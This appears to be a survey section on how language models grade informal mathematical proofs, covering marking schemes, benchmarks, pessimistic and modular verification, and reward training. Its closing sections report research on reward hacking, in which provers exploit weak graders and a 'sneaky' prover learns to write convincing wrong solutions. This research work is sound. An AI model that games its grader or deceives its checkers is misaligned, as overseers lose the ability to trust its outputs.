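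Ma and colleagues give the marking scheme for problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO as an example. P is a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients and no repeated roots, and P(0) is not zero. For some positive k less than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. Contestants must prove that P has a root that is not real. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction in four steps.

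| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case n = k + 1. | 1 |
| Show by counting that two divisors of degree k have a zero coefficient in the same position. | 2 |
| Deduce that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row. | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have only real, distinct roots. | 2 |

The scheme also gives at most 3 points to a proof that stops after the counting step, and at most 5 to one with a flawed argument for the last step. Quoting theorems or working through examples earns nothing. To apply such a scheme, a grader has to find the errors and work out which steps they affect. If a solution takes a different route, the grader also has to decide which of its steps correspond to those in the scheme.

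### Measures of agreement

The simplest measures of how closely a grader agrees with an expert are the average difference in points and the share of scores within one point of the expert's. Neither corrects for chance, so if most proofs in a collection are bad, a grader can do well on both by giving every proof a 0.

Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones. Let D be the average squared difference between two graders' scores for the same proof. Let D₀ be the average squared difference one gets by comparing every score from one grader with every score from the other. Then

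κ = 1 − D / D₀.

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7. A grader who gives them 1, 0, 7 and 6 is off by one point twice, so D is 0.5, D₀ is 21.5, and κ is 0.98. A grader who gives them 7, 0, 7 and 7 is off by seven points once, so D is 12.25, D₀ is 24.5, and κ is 0.5. A grader who gives every proof a 7 gets a κ of 0.

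Researchers often measure a grader's verdicts by precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are right, and recall is the share of right proofs that the grader accepts. When the task is to find errors, precision is the share of flagged errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the grader flags.

Experts also disagree, which limits how high any grader can score on these measures. In Ma and colleagues' ProofBench, experts' scores were within one point of each other on 87.5% of the solutions that more than one expert marked. On Trojan-Bench, the test set in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, two experts gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

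### What marking schemes and reference solutions add

ProofBench contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, with one solution per problem from each of three models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Five experts scored the 435 solutions. Ma and colleagues then tested six models as graders, varying the input each received, and got the best results from o3.

| What o3 received besides the problem and the proof | Average error in points | Within one point of the experts | Average score minus experts' score |
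|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, and it helped weaker graders even more. DeepSeek-R1's average error fell from 2.84 points to 1.30 when it had the scheme. Without either document, o3 overscored the weakest proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without these documents can't assess how far a proof has got towards a solution.

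Their final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median score. Its average error is 0.93 points. To test whether it could pick out good proofs, they had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and each grader chose the one it rated best. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points, close to the 4.62 that a perfect grader would have achieved. A grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, partly because it couldn't rank two proofs with the same verdict.

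These results somewhat overstate ProofGrader's accuracy, because it used the same marking schemes as the experts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. When Ma and colleagues replaced those schemes with newly generated ones, ProofGrader agreed less with the experts, even when the same model wrote the new schemes. Some of a scheme's benefit therefore comes from shared conventions, such as how many points to deduct for a missing case, rather than from better detection of errors.

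Graders do much worse without this help. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-scored solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems. They sorted the solutions into four categories of roughly equal size (correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect) and gave the graders only the problem and the solution. The most accurate grader, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

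The same researchers report much better results for an automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and given reference solutions and grading guidelines. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.93 and 0.96 on two sets of problems. However, these correlations compare the average scores of 14 models over 30 problems, not the scores of single proofs. If a grader's errors on single proofs are independent and typically about 2 points, the error in an average over 30 proofs is typically about 0.4 points. Adding one point to every model's average would also leave the correlation unchanged, so correlation does not detect uniform leniency. A grader can therefore rank models well but be unreliable on single proofs. Luong and colleagues recommend using theirs alongside human checks when individual grades matter.

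Trojan-Bench, from October 2026, tests graders on errors that people planted. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and introduced faults such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems, each chosen to lose particular points on the marking scheme. They tested 20 models on the resulting 48 solutions. Given a reference solution and a marking scheme, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.69 with its scores averaged over 16 attempts. No model matched the experts' 0.76, and none exceeded 0.53 without the reference solution and marking scheme.

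With only 48 solutions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.76 could easily be due to chance. The test also left out the strongest models available by then, such as GPT-6 Astra. The much larger drop without the documents is more convincing, and it fits the results from ProofBench.

Marking schemes can also make small models too lenient on proofs with planted errors. These proofs closely follow correct ones, so each line of the scheme resembles something in the proof, and small models tended to award points for the resemblance. Qwen3-8B scored solutions 2.9 points too high on average when it had the scheme and the reference solution, with a kappa of 0.08, compared with 1.0 point too high and a kappa of 0.28 without them.

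Without the documents, several stronger models became too harsh, whereas on ProofBench graders became too lenient. GPT-5, for example, went from scoring 1.0 point too high to 0.6 too low. This may be because graders give scores closer to the middle of the scale when they are uncertain. That would raise scores on ProofBench, where most solutions are poor, and lower them for solutions that keep much of a correct proof.

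### Flawed proofs that graders accept

A grader can accept about the right share of proofs and still make many mistakes. Gonzalez and colleagues had five models write proofs for 272 problems in ten university subjects, and seven models grade them using a rubric for each problem. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, but DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. The totals were similar because these mistakes partly cancelled out. GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores were closest to the experts' across the widest range of subjects, accepted 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%.

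*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, tested newer models as graders on 888 proofs from undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. The models received no reference solution and had to give reasons for their verdicts. Another language model compared these reasons with experts' notes.

| Grader | Right proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
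| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 32.0% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reasons were wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. The benchmark's main score therefore counts a verdict only if the reasons are sound, and combines the results on correct and flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score, 65.1 out of 100. The researchers favoured proofs on which a screening model had reached different verdicts in repeated runs. This makes the benchmark's proofs harder to judge than average, so graders would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

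The models that accepted fewer flawed proofs also rejected more correct ones. When GPT-5.5 rejected a correct proof, it was nearly always because it was too strict, for example by treating a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error. Skill at writing proofs only partly predicts skill at grading them. On 31 problems for which the researchers tested both, the better proof writers were generally better at rejecting flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but the correlation between proof writing and the overall grading score was only 0.21.

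Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, examined how graders come to accept flawed proofs. Sometimes a grader repeats the faulty step in its own analysis and declares it valid. Other times it supplies a missing justification and credits the proof with it. Defending a high mark for the cupcake solution required a similar repair. A strong mathematician can make the same mistake, because gaps that are easier to fill are also easier to overlook.

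One of the instructions they tested uses this habit by telling the grader to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any real repair. They gave GPT-OSS-120B this and 11 other specialised instructions on 140 flawed proofs. At least one instruction led the model to the known error in 137 of the proofs, but with the strictest single instruction it found only 108. This suggests that the model often has the mathematical ability to find an error but doesn't look for it. The evidence is weakened because another language model had identified the "known" errors and the researchers checked only 15 of them. With the fault-finding instructions, the model also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

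Leniency varies by subject as well. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, most of the leniency was in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's scores were about 0.15 too low. The researchers think that experts in that field let proofs omit routine steps that these models require.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models favour their own proofs when grading. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high, while its scores for o3's proofs were about right. But DeepSeek-R1 also overrated Gemini's proofs, by 0.96 points, so those proofs may simply have looked better than they were. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no such favouritism after allowing for proof quality and each grader's general strictness.

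It is also unclear how much instructions can change a grader's standards. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote two rubrics for each problem. The expert rubric allowed steps that a specialist would consider trivial, while the course rubric held proofs to the standards of an undergraduate class and penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. The experts graded with the expert rubric only. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with theirs at 0.69 with the expert rubric and 0.67 with the course rubric, so the extra restrictions made little difference.

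Naik and colleagues, on the other hand, found that the wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. Telling graders to check proofs strictly, step by step, made them reject many more correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected) by 27.3%. It may be easier to change how closely a model checks a proof than to change the standard it applies.

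### Unstable scores and repeated grading

Naik and colleagues had each model judge every proof three times to measure how often its verdict changed. Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict all three times on only 76.8% of the ProofBench solutions. Larger models were more consistent, as were models that spent more effort on reasoning.

Repeated grading helps with this. Naik and colleagues combined 12 verdicts from eight different instructions and accepted a proof if at least eight of the verdicts were favourable. When they repeated the whole procedure three times, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same result each time for 92.0% of the proofs. Combining the verdicts also raised its balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

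Having a model grade the same solution repeatedly helps less. On Trojan-Bench, taking the most common of 16 scores raised kappa by about 5% on average over a single attempt. It did nothing for GPT-4o, whose kappa stayed at 0.06 because it overrated the solutions in nearly the same way every time. The Trojan-Bench researchers had more success when the model first argued for each possible score from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rated these arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, still below the experts' 0.76.

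The rule for combining verdicts also matters. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive open models grade all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, this time with reference solutions. A proof counted as correct if the experts gave it 6 or 7 points. The experts failed 65.9% of the solutions, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with them that often.

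| Rule for accepting a proof | Agreement with experts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepts it | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B accepts it | 84.2% | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B accepts it | 80.1% | 64.0% | 95.3% |
| At least two of the three accept it | 86.3% | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three accept it | 87.9% | 85.5% | 77.7% |

Accepting a proof only when all three models did gave the highest precision and, in repeated runs on a sample of 200 solutions, the most stable results. The experts had still failed about one in seven of the proofs accepted this way. On the same 200 solutions, the best of these models agreed with the experts about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Grading a proof with GPT-OSS-120B cost about a sixth of a cent, roughly a hundredth of the price of Opus, so running several graders can be inexpensive.

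Requiring all three models to accept a proof would screen out far more bad proofs if the models made independent mistakes. Grayzel's figures imply that DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Gemma accepted about 10%, 18% and 28%, respectively, of the proofs that experts had failed. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept the same failed proof only about 0.5% of the time, but the actual rate was about 7%. Some of these proofs may have been borderline, or the experts may have been wrong to fail them. But the overlap also suggests that some errors are hard for all three models to detect, and that adding more graders of the same kind would do little to catch them.

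### How many accepted proofs are right?

The share of accepted proofs that are correct depends on how many of the submitted proofs are correct, as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones, and it grades 1,000 proofs. If half of them are correct, it accepts 475 correct proofs and 50 incorrect ones, so about 90% of the accepted proofs are correct. If only a tenth are correct, the same grader accepts 95 correct proofs and 90 incorrect ones, and the share falls to about 51%.

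In general, let p be the share of candidate proofs that are right, t the share of right proofs that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. The precision is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The same calculation works with measured rates. The table's results hold only if these rates stay the same as the share of correct proofs changes. The graders judged different sets of proofs, so the table is not a ranking of them.

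| Grader | Right proofs accepted (t) | Wrong proofs accepted (f) | Precision if half are right | Precision if a tenth are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 10% | 90% | 51% |
| Three open models, unanimous (Grayzel) | 77.7% | 6.8% | 92% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (*AdvancedMathBench*) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 75% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (*AdvancedMathBench*) | 96.4% | 62.1% | 61% | 15% |

On hard problems, models produce few correct proofs, so p is small and precision depends mostly on f. When a tenth of the proofs are correct, accepting all the correct ones instead of 95% would raise the example grader's precision only from 51% to 53%. Accepting 1% of the wrong ones instead of 10% would raise it from 51% to 91%. A stricter grader is therefore usually worth using on hard problems, even if it rejects some correct proofs, as long as the model can produce more attempts.

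More attempts also increase the chance that the grader accepts a wrong proof. Suppose a model writes 20 proofs for an open problem and all of them are wrong. If the grader accepts each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Someone who sees only the accepted proof could easily believe that the model has solved the problem. To interpret the grader's verdict, they would need to know how many attempts it rejected and how often it accepts wrong proofs of similar difficulty.

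## What makes automatic checking of informal proofs more reliable?

When most candidate proofs are wrong, the usefulness of an LLM grader depends mainly on how many wrong proofs it accepts. Stricter instructions lower that number, but they also make the grader reject more correct proofs. Researchers have tried to improve this trade-off by running the grader several times, splitting the proof into parts, testing each reported error separately, or training models to write proofs that are easier to check.

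### Missed errors and false alarms

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models find errors step by step. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent competition problems and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, which took more than 500 hours. A step counted as right only if it was correct, was adequately justified and did not rely on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely right.

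The researchers tested 29 models as graders, all since overtaken by newer ones. The weak graders marked nearly every step as right, so they failed mostly by missing errors rather than by rejecting correct steps. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1, for example, recognised about 98% of the right steps but only 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5, the best grader, averaged 87% across right and wrong steps.

### Rejecting a proof if any check finds an error

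If a grader misses errors more often than it reports false ones, one report of an error should outweigh several favourable verdicts. Pessimistic verification therefore runs the grader several times and rejects the proof if any run reports an error.

Suppose a grader has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a certain proof on each reading. In nine independent readings, a majority will report the flaw only about 10% of the time, so a majority vote is less likely to catch the flaw than a single reading. At least one of the nine will report it about 96% of the time.

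If a grader accepts a share t of correct proofs and a share f of wrong ones in one run, n independent runs will all accept shares of tⁿ and fⁿ, provided that all proofs are equally hard to judge. With t = 95% and f = 10%, two runs would both accept about 90% of the correct proofs and 1% of the wrong ones. Real graders gain less because they miss some of the same errors in every run.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of steps checked. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, all of them correct, and a grader checks each step separately with a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no alarm is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so pessimistic verification rejects about 63% of such proofs. To keep this figure below 5%, the grader could raise a false alarm on at most about one step in 2,000.

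*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of arranging the checks. In the simple version, the grader reads the whole proof several times. In the vertical version, the proof is divided into short chunks and the grader focuses on one at a time. In the progressive version, the grader checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops after any round in which it finds an error. The progressive version therefore uses little computation on obviously bad proofs, and it performed best for the amount of computation it used.

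With up to seven checks per proof, the progressive version cut GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate for flawed olympiad proofs from about 34% to 18%. It also lowered the acceptance rate for correct proofs from 92% to 85%. Majority voting made almost no difference.

Some apparent false alarms pointed to real errors. Huang and colleagues read 70 of the reports that led their method to reject proofs labelled correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, 8 of 10 reports identified a critical error that the human annotators had missed. For GPT-5-mini it was 10 of 20, but for the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 reports were baseless. The researchers were judging their own method on few cases. Still, how often pessimistic checking rejects correct proofs seems to depend heavily on the model, and the benchmarks probably overstate it for strong models.

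### Rewriting a proof into self-contained modules

Pseudo-Formalization, a four-step method from Barkallah and colleagues, gives a proof some of the structure of a Lean file while keeping it in ordinary language.

1. **Translate.** A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules. Each has premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. The model also records which other modules each one relies on and which assumptions it inherits. Circular dependencies are not allowed. In an optional repair loop, the model compares the new version with the original and corrects discrepancies.
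2. **Check each module.** The model receives one module, the assumptions it inherits, and the statements of the results it uses, but not their proofs. Taking those results as correct, it decides whether the module's proof establishes its conclusion.
3. **Calibrate.** The model reads all the error reports and decides which ones matter under a stated standard of strictness, so that a typo need not sink a proof.
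4. **Repeat.** The procedure runs several times, and an error found in any run counts.

Modules help catch errors such as the faulty step from x² = 5x to x = 5. When this step is its own module, its only premise is x² = 5x, so the checker can detect that nothing rules out x = 0. In a long proof, a reader might assume that an earlier page had ruled it out. The same method exposed the sign error in the olympiad solution about functions on the rational numbers.

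The translation itself can go wrong. A model that rewrites a proof may accidentally fill a gap, and the checker will then approve an argument that the original author never gave. The repair loop reduces this risk, but it relies on the same model.

On *Hard2Verify*, Barkallah and colleagues compared Pseudo-Formalization with a grader that reads the whole solution, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. After eight runs, each method had found about 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. Checking the original steps one at a time worked less well, with or without the rest of the solution provided. Translating the proof also helped when the model graded it as a whole, so part of the benefit comes from the translation itself.

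Research papers were much harder to check. The team collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced a correction to a specific lemma, theorem or proposition. The papers contained 109 known errors, some of them serious. One author wrote that the proof of a lemma was wrong and that nobody knew whether the paper's main result was true. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors, though Pseudo-Formalization found more than the ordinary grader.

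Both methods also reported several other errors per paper. Some of these may be real, because the authors had disclosed only the errors they knew about, so this test can't establish the rate of false alarms. The test is also lenient, because a checker gets credit for naming the right lemma even if it gives the wrong reason.

A third test required the checker to give the right reason for its verdict. It used 16 solutions from the second batch of First Proof on which the referees had agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct. In their reports, the referees had identified 24 distinct errors. The results below come from a single run with GPT-5.5.

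| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grader reads the whole proof | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Pseudo-Formalization | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The difference in recall is about three errors out of 24, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it agrees with the results on the papers and with a smaller test in which the method helped three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes. Further runs raised the method's recall to 0.71 but barely improved the ordinary grader's. The method still missed about three in ten of the errors that referees had found.

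### Testing each reported error

OSVerify, the system described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, aims to reduce false alarms by using separate agents to find errors and to confirm them. It relies on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. On research-level proofs, GPT-OSS-120B gave a flawed solution a higher rejection score than a correct one about 68% of the time. When the same model judged proposed errors one at a time, it scored a fatal error above a harmless or imaginary one about 90% of the time.

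The system works in three stages.

1. **Propose.** A language model divides the solution in two, and then divides each part again unless it is already simple enough. For the whole solution and for every part, an agent called the proposer lists possible errors. It always has the full solution available, so it doesn't lose the context.
2. **Validate.** For each proposed error, an agent called the validator decides whether it is imaginary, minor or substantial, meaning that it invalidates the solution. The validator does this 16 times.
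3. **Decide.** The score of a proposed error is the share of the 16 judgements that call it substantial. The solution's score is the highest score among its proposed errors, and the system rejects the solution if this reaches a chosen threshold.

Taking the highest score keeps the pessimistic principle that one real error is enough to reject a proof, while the validator prevents false alarms from accumulating. In the earlier example of a correct proof with 100 steps and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, a validator that confirms only one false alarm in 20 reduces the chance of rejecting the proof from 63% to about 5%. If it also confirms 90% of the real errors, the checker loses only a tenth of those it had found. These figures assume independent mistakes, but a validator built on the same model as the proposer may well make the same mistakes.

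The researchers set the threshold by limiting how many correct solutions the system could reject, then measured how many flawed ones it caught. This table shows the share of flawed solutions GPT-OSS-120B caught when the limit was 5% of correct solutions.

| Method | Putnam problems | *Hard2Verify* | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 readings of the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
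| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Adding more votes on whole solutions eventually stopped helping. Extra votes give a better estimate of how likely the model is to reject a solution, but they don't make the model better at spotting errors.

Suppose an expert receives 1,000 research-level proofs, of which 100 are correct. Without a filter, the expert would read ten proofs for each correct one. At the rates in the last column, voting would pass 95 correct proofs and 577 flawed ones, reducing that number to about seven. OSVerify would reduce it to about five, and the trained validator to about 4.6.

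These rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tested the threshold on the same solutions they used to choose it. The sets were also small. Liu (2026), a member of the OSVerify team, reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the First Proof set had 35 correct solutions and 59 flawed ones. A 5% limit on 35 solutions allows one wrongful rejection, so a single unusual proof can move the threshold considerably.

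OSVerify's validator also works with other methods of finding errors. On *Hard2Verify*, Pseudo-Formalization alone could not reject any flawed solutions without also rejecting some correct ones. When the validator tested its error reports, Pseudo-Formalization rejected 92.6% of the flawed solutions and none of the correct ones.

The OSVerify team also reports several cases from research mathematics, where it ran the system with stronger models. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed, but the main conclusions still held after the corrections. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years, after twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found none. Liu was also an author of that draft. He describes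 another manuscript, on a different conjecture, in which OSVerify caught a major error and then a second one after the repaired proof had passed three other AI reviews.

Confirmed errors are good evidence that a checker can find mistakes other systems miss, but they do not show how many it misses itself or how many false alarms someone had to read to find the real ones. The team chose the cases and reported the results itself, so an independent trial on papers chosen in advance would be more informative. Liu estimates that checking a paper takes one to five hours and less than a tenth of a weekly subscription allowance, so cost is not a major obstacle to such a trial.

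### Using Lean on single steps

A checker can also use Lean without translating the whole proof. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the first wrong step and uses Lean to gather evidence about individual inferences.

The system has to submit the disputed step to Lean rather than the whole theorem, because a true theorem, such as the one about odd numbers, can have a faulty informal proof. Even then, the Lean version of the step may drop an assumption or reverse an implication, and proving that altered statement does not show whether the original step is valid.

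FaithSieve deals with both problems in stages.

1. It breaks the proof into small transitions and records the assumptions and the current goal before and after each one.
2. A language model rates how suspicious each transition looks. The system selects the earliest suspicious one, along with a few that come before it.
3. It writes out what must be true for each selected transition to be valid. If the proof splits into cases, for example, the cases must cover every possibility.
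4. It translates this claim into Lean, or sends it to computer algebra software if it is a plain numerical calculation.
5. A language model compares the Lean statement with the original claim. Lean's result counts as strong evidence only if the two agree closely enough.
6. The system combines the evidence and names the first wrong step, or declares the proof correct.

The comparison in the fifth stage produces a score from 0 to 1,

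S = √(S_prem · S_conc) · S_hol,

where S_prem measures how well the Lean statement preserves the premises, S_conc does the same for the conclusion, and S_hol covers broader faults such as a reversed implication. Because the formula multiplies the parts, a statement with perfect premises still scores 0 if its conclusion is entirely wrong.

With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve gave exactly the right verdict on 81.4% of 350 olympiad proofs in algebra and number theory, compared with 72.3% when the model judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, it scored 84.5%, compared with 75.0%. Some of the gain may come from dividing the proof and spending more computation on it, since Pseudo-Formalization benefits from dividing proofs into modules without using Lean. Lean's kernel also can't guarantee the final verdict, because language models choose the transitions, write the claims and decide whether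 the translation is faithful.

### Training a prover with a grader's scores

Better graders can also replace the answer key in reinforcement learning, so developers can train models on problems that require a proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, starting from 17,503 competition problems.

The first step was to train a grader to list a proof's faults and predict the score an expert would give it. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the grader's.

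This reward doesn't stop a grader from giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults that are supposed to justify it. To prevent this, the team added a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. With its judgement included in the reward, the average quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the meta-verifier itself measured the quality of the reports.

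Next, the team trained a prover to write a proof and then assess its own work. With the format correct, the reward was

R = 0.76 × (the grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-assessment).

A worthless proof scores 0 if the prover presents it as complete and 0.24 if the prover accurately describes its faults. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. The prover therefore scores highest by finding and repairing its errors, and scores higher by admitting any it can't repair than by hiding them.

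As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples. The team had the grader examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. A proof with confirmed faults received the lowest score, and a proof with none received a 1. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgements. But if the grader always misses some kind of error, the procedure labels proofs with that error as correct, and the next grader learns to accept such proofs.

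For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times and revised the best ones. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These results are good evidence that the training improved real proofs, because they were graded by human experts rather than by the grader that had supplied the reward.

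*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) applied a less compute-intensive version of the idea to a model with only four billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, following the method of Ma and colleagues. During training, another small model, GPT-OSS-20B, used these schemes to score proofs from 0 to 7.

Partial credit lets the model learn from a problem even when all 16 of its attempts fail, because the attempts that got furthest score higher than the others.

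| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitating proofs by *DeepSeekMath-V2* | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| The same, combining many attempts per problem | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% |

The grader's rewards clearly helped on ProofBench, but they added almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench beyond what the model had gained from imitation. Gemini 3 Pro assigned the scores, so they alone can't rule out that the model had merely learned to write proofs that LLM graders score highly, whether or not they are correct. An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs, agreed with Gemini on most problems and found no clear sign of such behaviour, although Gemini was sometimes slightly generous. The two differed widely on one problem, where Gemini had given a high score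 to a long geometry calculation that contained an algebraic error and too many gaps.

### When a prover learns to persuade

Training a prover on a grader's scores rewards any proof the grader accepts, including proofs with errors the grader misses. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a model raises its reward by exploiting faults in the scoring.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, graded whether each final answer was right. The researchers kept the answer key out of this training and used it to measure accuracy. After an initial improvement, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and a developer without the key would have seen only the rising reward.

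Adding a critic that argues against each solution before the grader decides kept the grader's judgement reliable for much longer. In this debate version, one model plays both solver and critic, and the critic earns whatever share of the grader's votes the solver loses. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training with the answer key. Accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

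The critic can exploit the grader too. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the grader favoured long texts. They had to limit objections to 150 words or fewer, which may be too short to explain a subtle error in a research proof. The grader also judged only final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate would protect a grader of complete arguments equally well.

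### Training for proofs that a weaker checker can follow

Prover-verifier games use such adversarial training to make solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI on school word problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, alternates between a helpful role, in which it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince a much smaller model, the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it earns them for convincing solutions with wrong answers.

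In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including sneaky ones from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the new verifier. As the verifier gets harder to fool, the helpful prover has to write solutions whose correctness a small model can recognise. The researchers proved that an idealised version of the game reaches a stable point exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the verifier accepts all of them, and no prover can get an incorrect solution accepted. Real neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

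To test whether people also benefit, the team gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. After the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and far more of them were correct.

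The model trained with the game was less accurate than the one trained only on answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at 60% and 80%. The game also produced a model skilled at deception. In a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed, contractors got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on.

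The relative size of the two models matters. Solutions were hard to read both when the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, measured by training computation, and when it was as large as the prover. The game also became unstable with the smaller verifier, while accuracy was high with the larger one. The sizes the team tried in between, from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's, all worked similarly well.

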